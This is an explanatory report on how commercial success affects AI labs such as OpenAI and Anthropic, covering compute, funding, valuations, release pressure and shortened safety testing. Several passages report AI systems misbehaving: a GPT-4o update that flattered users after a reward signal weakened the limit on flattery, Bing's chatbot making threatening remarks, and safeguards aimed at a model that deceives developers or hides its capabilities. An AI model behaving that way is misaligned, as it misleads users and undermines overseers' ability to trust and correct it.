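# How commercial success changes an AI lab: pressure to release, investment, hiring, compute and safety priorities

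## What an AI lab spends money on, and what makes a lab safety-focused

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and usually also sells access to them. Some labs, such as Google DeepMind, are part of a much larger corporation. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are independent and have to find their own funding. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promised at the start to put the safe development of AI first, and both later released a product that did far better than their staff had expected. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Code, a tool for programmers, some years later. Success on that scale changes what a lab can afford and may also change what it treats as urgent.

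### Compute and its uses

A lab's largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it uses to train and run its models. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once, or rival designs such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The industry measures compute in money, chips or gigawatts of electrical power. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

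A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them step by step until the model can predict the next word (more exactly the next token, often a fragment of a word) across a vast body of text. The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of the cost. Before that run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that the lab never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimated 12.3% and 22.6%. These percentages are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about chip prices and how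 fully each run used its chips. Still, a lab that wants a better model evidently needs a lot of compute for experiments all year round.

Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model for its users. When someone types a question, the chips turn the text into numbers, multiply these by the model's weights and produce one token of the answer, then repeat the calculation for the next token. This computation costs money for every answer. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per interaction, as Kahn reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). For a free product with millions of users, that probably came to millions of dollars a month.

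Labs' internal use of their own models is newer. Staff run the models to write code, carry out experiments, prepare training data and audit other models for safety problems. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding share-based pay, in April 2026. The value of this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

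Labs seldom publish how they split their compute. Epoch AI estimated from investor documents seen by journalists that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving. The documents dated from September of that year, so the last quarter was a projection. Anthropic's figures are firmer because they come from the prospectus it filed in October 2026, the disclosure a US company makes before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* put training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more. Anthropic does not report internal use separately, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that sum went into new models. Its customers paid $16.29 billion in the same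 six months, nearly seven times the cost of serving them, so list prices are a poor measure of what internal use costs the company.

All of this work uses the same chips. Training and serving both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so hardware that can do one can generally do the other. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and its prospectus calls compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, described this sharing at Project Rainier, an Amazon data centre complex where Claude was running on a million Trainium 2 chips. Most of the chips serve customers. In the evening Anthropic uses some of them for training, then pauses those runs during the day, when customers come back.

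The chips are not perfectly interchangeable. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company trains its leading models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines. In a shortage, though, giving customers more compute leaves less for research unless the lab can rent more, and OpenAI often could not after ChatGPT took off. Evan Morikawa, who led the engineering team behind ChatGPT, explained to Gergely in *Scaling ChatGPT* that there were no more GPUs to buy or rent, so the message "We are at capacity" that users saw was literally true.

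### Researchers, data and early losses

Besides compute, a lab needs researchers and data. Experienced researchers are expensive. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, earned $1.9 million a year in his early years there, even though it was still a non-profit, according to tax records that Kahn cites. Training data consists of text, images and computer code, along with hired workers' judgments about which of a model's answers are better. Labs also generate training data with their own models, so part of what they spend on data goes to compute.

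A lab has to pay most of these costs before it has much to sell. In documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, and costs of $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other operating expenses. Anthropic started from a similar position, with revenue of $41 million in 2023. In the table below, Anthropic's costs are its revenue plus the operating loss that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives for each period.

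| Lab and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 (projected) | just under $30 million | $545 million | about 5% |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | $3.4 billion | about 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.7 billion | about 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $17.0 billion | about 96% |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Until then, it depended on investors to cover its losses.

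Labs are growing so fast that a year's revenue is out of date by the time the year ends, so they prefer to quote run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The simplest version multiplies the latest month by twelve. Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, but its run-rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion because sales had risen so steeply. In May 2026, its funding announcement gave a run-rate above $47 billion (Willison, 2026). Actual revenue for that quarter was $11.6 billion, which comes to about the same figure when multiplied by four. A company will earn its run-rate over the following year only if sales stay at least as high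 as in the period used to calculate it.

### The founding purposes of OpenAI and Anthropic

A safety-focused lab is one whose founders or founding documents put safe development ahead of profit. This definition covers the lab's stated purpose, which may differ from how it behaves. Safety research is meant to make models behave as intended and to detect and prevent harm from them, while capability research is meant to make models able to do more. The two can overlap. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and makes it both better behaved and easier to sell.

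OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers pledged $1 billion, though Kahn found from tax records that only a fraction arrived. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In March 2019 the lab, by then about 100 people, set up a company to raise the billions of dollars it now expected to need for compute and staff. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit,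 whose board kept control. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came before their returns. OpenAI (2019) also wrote that it saw most value in developing new technology rather than commercial products. The company later dropped the capped-profit form, and since October 2025 it has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

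Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. They told Vox in 2023 that they left because they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million, it called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said that the money would pay for compute-heavy research into large systems that people can steer, interpret and rely on. It earmarked its next $580 million for infrastructure to run large-scale experiments on the safety of such models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the founders started the company because they thought AI might match the industrial and scientific revolutions in its impact, perhaps starting within a decade, and they were not confident that it would go well. They too chose to form a public benefit corporation. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Vox that Anthropic warned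 investors who cared only about returns that it might not suit them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, explains that the founders still hold just over half of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, while a trust elects most of the board.

OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to work on safety while building advanced AI themselves. OpenAI argued in its Charter that advocacy alone would be insufficient and that it had to be at the cutting edge of what AI can do. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. Vox observed that a company has obvious reasons to like this argument. A safety-focused lab that accepts it has to buy the same things as any other frontier lab, and so has to raise similar amounts of money.

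### From one success to the next model

Friar describes OpenAI's growth as a cycle in which compute supports research, research yields stronger models, stronger models attract users, and the revenue from those users pays for more compute. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Compute and revenue rose together, but three years of figures are not enough to establish which drove the other, and Friar, as finance chief, has an interest in persuading investors that more compute brings more revenue. Sales alone could not have paid for the expansion, since OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024, well below what Epoch AI estimates it spent on compute.

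When a product does far better than its makers expected, customers want improvements and rivals hurry to catch up. This creates release pressure, because each month of delay to the next model hurts the lab more than it used to. The success also attracts investment, which the lab spends on compute and staff to build the next model. If that model sells too, the sequence repeats on a larger scale. At Anthropic, each version of Claude now shortens the process by doing part of the work of building its successor. The steps do not always happen in this order. Anthropic links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a lab has to pay for capacity before it knows whether its next model will succeed.

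Safety research depends on this sequence like everything else in the lab, and growth can both help and hurt it. Suppose a lab of 100 people has 20 working on safety, and after a great success it employs 2,000, with 200 working on safety. Ten times as many people now do the work, but the safety share, the fraction of staff or compute that goes to safety research, has halved. The headcount matters more if safety problems take a fixed amount of effort to solve, and the share matters more if the problems grow along with the models. Neither number is a measure of whether the lab would hold back a profitable model over a doubt about its safety when customers are waiting and the compute contracts are already signed. Can a lab founded to make AI safe keep that aim ahead of release and growth once success has made both much more valuable to it?

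## How an unexpected success creates pressure to release faster

A success is unexpected when far more people use a product than its lab prepared for. When a lab plans its growth, it orders chips ahead of demand, hires people to support customers, and decides in advance which tests a new version has to pass. After an unexpected success, it has to do all this while customers are already waiting.

A lab that expects to grow can also badly underestimate how much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a developer conference in May 2026 that the company had planned for growth of ten times a year "and yet we saw 80x", according to VentureBeat. The 80-fold figure is an annual rate for the first quarter and, if compounded, means that revenue and usage roughly tripled in three months, compared with the rise of about 78% that Anthropic had prepared for. Amodei blamed this gap for the company's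 shortage of compute, which led it to partner with a rival, Elon Musk, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI started work on what became ChatGPT in the summer of 2022. Applied, the group that turned the company's research into products, then had about 30 engineers. A few of them, along with some designers, researchers and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took over a room and began trying out ideas, Morikawa recalled in an interview with Gergely (2023) in *Inside OpenAI*.

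OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and called it a "low-key research preview". Many employees outside the project did not notice, including some who worked on safety. Some employees who knew about the release placed bets on how many people would try ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days. These details come from an Atlantic article that Willison (2023) quotes, and the account of the betting pool comes from one employee.

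OpenAI was under some pressure to release quickly even before ChatGPT succeeded, so the success cannot explain all the haste that followed. A later Atlantic article, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, reports that some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product. Altman went ahead, hoping to beat a competitor to market and to see how ordinary people would use the technology.

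ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and OpenAI did not have enough GPUs to serve them. Morikawa told Gergely that Microsoft's cloud had GPUs in many parts of the world, so a small team was soon running ChatGPT wherever GPUs were free, even far from users.

By May the GPU shortage was delaying new features. Altman met about 20 developers and start-up founders in London that month, and one of them, Raza Habib, published an account of the meeting. The post was taken down at OpenAI's request, but *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023) describes its contents from surviving copies. In March OpenAI had announced a version of GPT-4 that could take in 32,000 tokens at once, but few customers had received it, and Altman blamed the lack of GPUs. OpenAI's services had also become slower and less reliable, which made business customers reluctant to build on them.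 An unexpected success can therefore slow a lab down temporarily while giving it more reasons to hurry.

OpenAI still changed ChatGPT almost every month in its first year. It added a paid subscription in February 2023, GPT-4 in March, web browsing in May, a tool for running code in July and a version for businesses in August. According to Habib, Altman had said in London that image features would be a priority for 2024, but OpenAI began releasing them in September 2023. By November, Applied had about 130 engineers.

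OpenAI took longer to develop rules for testing. It announced its Preparedness team, set up to measure catastrophic risks, in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch. The team's testing rules had their first big trial in spring 2024, on a model that OpenAI was in a hurry to release.

### How Claude Code grew

Anthropic's success came more slowly, and its staff saw more of it coming. Boris Cherny, the engineer who built Claude Code, joined the company in September 2024 and worked in Labs, a small group that tried out odd product ideas. "We had no idea whether they were going to work," Cherny told Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. Nobody had asked for a coding product. Cherny was trying to learn Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses Claude, and an early version of the tool controlled Cherny's music.

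The first internal post about Claude Code at Anthropic got two likes, according to the interview notes *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*. In November 2024 the team gave colleagues a version they could use for real work. About 20% of Anthropic's engineers tried it on the first day, and half were using it by the fifth. The Pragmatic Engineer reported that Cherny then felt fairly confident it could succeed outside the company. Staff debated whether to release it at all, because a tool that made Anthropic's engineers faster might be worth more if kept secret.

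Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and few programmers used it at first. Use rose sharply in May, when the company released two stronger models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Adoption kept accelerating after that. By late 2026, Claude Code had become a main source of Anthropic's growth, along with the Claude chatbot, according to TheWrap.

Claude Code's success seems to have been only partly a surprise. The first-hand accounts nearly all come from Cherny, who gave them after the tool had succeeded and may remember more confidence than there was at the time. The idea seems to have been an accident, but the tool's popularity with Anthropic's engineers gave the company about three months' notice that programmers might want it. Anthropic had also chosen programming on purpose, as the first step in a plan to teach its models to write code, then to use tools, then to operate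 computers. Nobody seems to have foreseen the scale of the success. Claude Code took about a year to exceed Anthropic's expectations, whereas ChatGPT exceeded OpenAI's in five days, but Anthropic still ran short of chips because it has to order capacity more than a year ahead.

### Where the pressure comes from

Customers press a lab mainly because they can leave. Habib's notes list a faster and cheaper GPT-4 among OpenAI's goals for 2023. A cheaper model also frees chips, which gives a lab that cannot serve everyone a second reason to release one soon. OpenAI also began to judge its work by how often people came back. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, hired a company to measure its audience. He told the New York Times for its investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) that this was controversial because colleagues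 were used to judging a system by how impressive it was. By April 2025 the daily or weekly return rate of users had become an important measure of success.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less than the model it replaced and was better at recognising mental health problems. Two months later Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all staff in a message that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the message. A target like this discourages delay, because a model released in January cannot help to meet it. It may also lead the company to encourage unhealthy use. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which recruited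 981 people to use ChatGPT daily, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often.

Rivals are the best-documented source of pressure. ChatGPT's success showed other technology companies how many people wanted a chatbot. Google declared a "code red" within weeks, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten its search business, as Goldman (2025) recalled. Google then released its own chatbot, Bard, which it later renamed Gemini. Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, in early 2023. In long conversations, the new chatbot made threatening remarks and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

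Three years later, Google's success put pressure on OpenAI. Google's Gemini chatbot gained 200 million users in three months, according to *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* (Edwards, 2025), and in November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat ChatGPT on some standard tests. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, first reported by The Information. A person familiar with the memo told Bloomberg that Altman had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* (Keegan) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was rushing out a new model, GPT-5.2, in response to Gemini 3. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

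OpenAI disputes part of this. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week, Fortune (2025) reported. Executives added that some business customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks. If so, the model existed before the memo, which can at most have affected how long OpenAI kept refining it. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was more open about speed. He told a Fortune (2025) conference that a big part of the aim was to speed up improvement in the areas the company had chosen. Under the code red, OpenAI moved people and chips to the product threatened by competition. It also delayed other products, including advertising, which it was counting on for revenue, according to Fortune (2025).

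Investors who buy into a lab after a success add to the pressure because they pay a price that assumes more growth. If growth stalls, their shares lose value even if the company hasn't shrunk. The most direct account concerns o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 while it was raising money. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites a source who said that Altman pushed to launch o1 almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, largely to convince investors that the company was still ahead. Many of the teams under Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, thought the model wasn't ready, but the company overruled them. Contracts can have a similar effect. Keegan connects the code red of 2025 to compute deals that OpenAI had already signed and could pay for only if ChatGPT stayed popular.

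Employees who own shares also gain when their company's value rises, and a successful release can raise it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that some of the people who joined OpenAI after ChatGPT cared more about building products and "the chance for a giant payday" than about safe artificial general intelligence. This is the reporters' interpretation, and no public evidence links a particular release to employees' desire to raise the value of their shares. Some of the people who asked for more testing time presumably owned shares too. The incentive may matter more at Anthropic now that it has sold shares to the public, since its staff will be able to look up the shares' value every day.

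Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that a race for market share, in which companies fear for their survival, gives AI developers a reason to spend their research money in an unbalanced way. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the subject. But Altman, whose own company is in the race, made a similar point at a conference in late 2026. According to TheWrap, he warned that competition to build more powerful AI could encourage excessive risk-taking.

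### Evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes tests for severe dangers, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. Testers rate a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, and in 2024 the company said it would not release a model rated high or critical. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply the framework.

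That July, The Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers had squeezed the work into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could keep its launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

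OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. An anonymous member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests because the team had held rehearsals and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The same person conceded that the schedule was too tight and that the team had decided not to work that way again.

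Kahn and colleagues reported much the same story in Fortune that October, using their own sources, after The Wall Street Journal had reported parts of it. In their version, the testers had nine days and worked 20 hours a day or more. Safety staff pleaded for more time with Murati, who had sometimes delayed launches at their request but this time told them the date could not change. Google was about to present new AI features at its annual conference on 14 May, and OpenAI wanted to go first. When OpenAI launched the model, the safety team had reached only a preliminary conclusion that it was safe. OpenAI denied that Google's conference had set the date and said that it decides when to release models based only on its own safety and readiness processes.

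The two sides also disagree about what the tests found. In its published assessment, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as a borderline medium risk for persuasion, or the ability to change people's minds, and a low risk in the other three categories. One of Fortune's sources said that a researcher at the company later found signs that persuasion should have been rated high, which would have barred the release. OpenAI replied that the later results came from a flaw in the test method. Outsiders cannot check this, and persuasion may be hard to measure. When OpenAI downgraded persuasion in the framework in April 2025, an outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that this kind of risk is difficult to evaluate before release. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, instead wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue.

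The Financial Times made a broader charge on 11 April 2025 in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and other groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but were getting days for o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted one current tester who called the change "reckless". These articles all repeat the same eight sources, so they count as one report. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

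Automation probably explains some of the drop, and testers can reuse methods they had to invent for GPT-4. The timing still fits the idea that success shortened the tests. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so six months of testing must have begun around September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. By the time of o3, OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and several strong competitors. But two models are a small sample, and much else at the company changed between them.

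Two weeks after that article, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users absurdly. When one user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that it had potential. Machine learning researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and it may encourage delusions or impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a ChatGPT update came to flatter users. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had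 been limiting flattery.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to please and had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway, finishing the rollout on 25 April, and began to withdraw it three days later.

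OpenAI admitted that this had been "the wrong call", but it never blamed haste. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its own guidelines discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI promised to treat problems like this as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user numbers look good.

In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in the code red memo, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Futurism discussed. Futurism took this to mean that OpenAI would accept more flattery to increase use. The quoted phrase does not establish that, since a company can also study users' reactions to find out when a model is flattering them. Simo said that GPT-5.2 improved on nearly every dimension of safety and that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures.

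### Whether haste made any release unsafe

Evidence that a lab was under pressure to hurry is not enough to show that haste made a release unsafe. One would also have to find a fault in the released model, show that the missing weeks of testing would have revealed it, and have some reason to think the lab would have acted on the finding. The reports about o1 and o3 do not identify such a fault. Some OpenAI staff thought o1 was not safe enough, and the team that refines a model's answers was still working on it after the launch, which Kahn and colleagues describe as unusual. But they do not name a specific danger in o1, and two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said in a statement that the company had evaluated it rigorously and delivered it safely.

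GPT-4o comes closer. If the researcher who questioned its persuasion rating was right, a longer test might have stopped the launch under OpenAI's own rules. But OpenAI rejects the researcher's finding, and nobody has traced any harm to the model's persuasiveness.

OpenAI's sycophantic update was undoubtedly flawed, but it is much less clear that haste caused the flaw. A longer trial with the same measurements would probably have shown again that users liked the model. However, staff were already working on a test for sycophancy, and some colleagues had warned that something was off, so a short delay might have been enough to catch the problem if the company had taken the warning seriously. Instead, it relied on the usage figures. It would also be a mistake to blame this release for every later tragedy.

 

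Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of them died. The update was live for only a few days, and some of these cases began before it. Altman acknowledged that the version OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and programming. That decision had more to do with keeping a popular product competitive than with a shortage of testing time.

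The lack of proven harm from rushed tests doesn't show that rushing is safe. OpenAI defended its assessment of GPT-4o partly by noting that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That is good evidence against common harms but weak evidence against rare, severe ones. If a hasty release had a 1% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, it would still look fine afterwards in 99 cases out of 100, and the lab might conclude that it could safely hurry again.

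Companies also argue that early release makes products safer, because the public finds problems that testers miss. "You have to get it out and test it with people," Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios in February 2023. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes this remark and argues that companies should keep new systems in the lab until they have fully tested them. The sycophantic update offers some support for both positions. Users noticed the flattery almost at once, and OpenAI restored the earlier version in about a day. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week by then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault could reach a very large number of them before anyone fixed it, and a company cannot take back dangerous instructions once a user has them.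 A lab also learns from public use only about the problems it looks for. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

The effect of pressure on decisions is easier to document than its effect on safety. Under the fallback plan for GPT-4o, a bad test result could change which version OpenAI launched, but probably not the launch date. The advisers who reviewed the results knew beforehand that they would have little time. Murati, who had been able to delay earlier models, could not or would not delay this one. At other times, OpenAI has put safety concerns ahead of a launch date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August 2026 it delayed a model called Astra because hackers might misuse it.

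Outsiders can also judge a release by whether the lab followed its own rules, which doesn't require proving harm, but they and the lab may disagree about what the rules require. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides what it can do. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case, according to Fortune (2026).

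## How success turns into investment

OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned for most of their history, so a popular product has helped them mainly by attracting more investment. An investor who buys shares in a young company is paying for profits it may make years later. The investor estimates how large the company's sales could become, how much would be left after costs and what such a business would then be worth, and discounts that value for the wait and the risk.

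The growth rate matters so much because growth compounds. Two hypothetical labs each sell $5 billion a year. Investors expect sales to grow by 30% a year at one lab, reaching about $14 billion after four years, and to double every year at the other, reaching about $80 billion. If investors assume that either lab will then be worth ten times its sales, and they want a return of 25% a year, they can pay about $58 billion for the slower lab today, or 12 times its current sales, and about $330 billion for the faster one, or 66 times its current sales.

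PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50% to justify the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in May 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 65% to 75% a year from May's run-rate of $47 billion. Anthropic grew twelvefold in 2025, but it was much smaller then. PitchBook put the current margin at about 44% and warned that no disclosure could confirm the revenue forecast. It estimated that the company would be worth 70% to 81% less if the margin fell below 35%.

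### Anthropic's sales of shares

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. In private funding rounds, companies usually quote it "post-money", which means it includes the new cash. Dividing the new cash by this valuation gives the fraction of the company that the new investors bought. The first three rows below use Anthropic's announcements from September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. The last row is the November 2026 listing, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

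| Sale | Cash raised | Valuation | Part of the company sold | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% | over $5 billion | under 37 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 5% | $81 billion | 19 |

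In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion, five times as much as it had the previous September, and sold about the same fraction of the company. Raising that much at the September price would have required selling more than a quarter of it. Existing owners also gain. Someone who held 10% after the September round and bought nothing more would have had roughly 8% after the listing, ignoring shares issued to staff and lenders, but the value of that holding would have risen from $18 billion to about $120 billion.

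Between the first and last of these sales, Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew about sixteenfold and its valuation about eightfold. Investors paid about half as much for each dollar of revenue in the last sale as in the first, so revenue growth can account for the whole rise in valuation. Claude Code contributed a growing share of that revenue. Its run-rate revenue was above $500 million in August 2025, around a tenth of the company's total, and above $2.5 billion in February 2026, or 18%. These figures probably understate how much programming matters to Anthropic, since other companies also build coding tools on Claude and pay for it separately.

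Anthropic set out to raise $5 billion in the summer of 2025, doubled the target when investor demand was strong, and eventually raised $13 billion, according to *Anthropic Is Now One of the Most Valuable Startups of All Time* (Shibu, 2025). *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) attributes the demand to how Anthropic's growth compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic forecast that its revenue run-rate would grow ninefold that year, while outsiders expected OpenAI's to rise from $5.5 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion. The article also notes that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in the round, although Dario Amodei had earlier rejected money from the Middle East.

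Adding up the headline sums would count some money twice, because the February round included part of an investment that Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced, and $15 billion of the May round came from earlier pledges by cloud companies. At the listing, Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion. The rest went to its seven founders, who sold shares worth about $280 million each, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026).

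Anthropic's valuation at the listing also depends on which shares you count. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that staff may receive later. The public bought about 7% of the existing shares. Freedom Bunker gives the May price as $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later split. At that price, the May valuation of $965 billion implies 16.4 billion shares. Only 13.2 billion existed after the listing, so the May valuation must have included future shares too, and $1.5 trillion is the better figure to compare with it.

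Alongside the public sale, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement (a sale to chosen buyers), bringing the total to $107.3 billion. The banks running the sale also had an option to buy 147 million more shares, which took the total to $119.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*).

Investors' reaction to slower growth before Anthropic's listing gives a rough indication of how much the growth rate affects a lab's valuation. In early October, investors were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. On 14 October, Anthropic told prospective investors that revenue had risen by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Growth was still very fast, but the slowdown disappointed some of them, and several began to consider about $1.5 trillion instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic logged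 net loss of over $80 billion* (2026). Investors were also becoming warier of AI companies in general that autumn, so the slowdown may not explain the whole difference.

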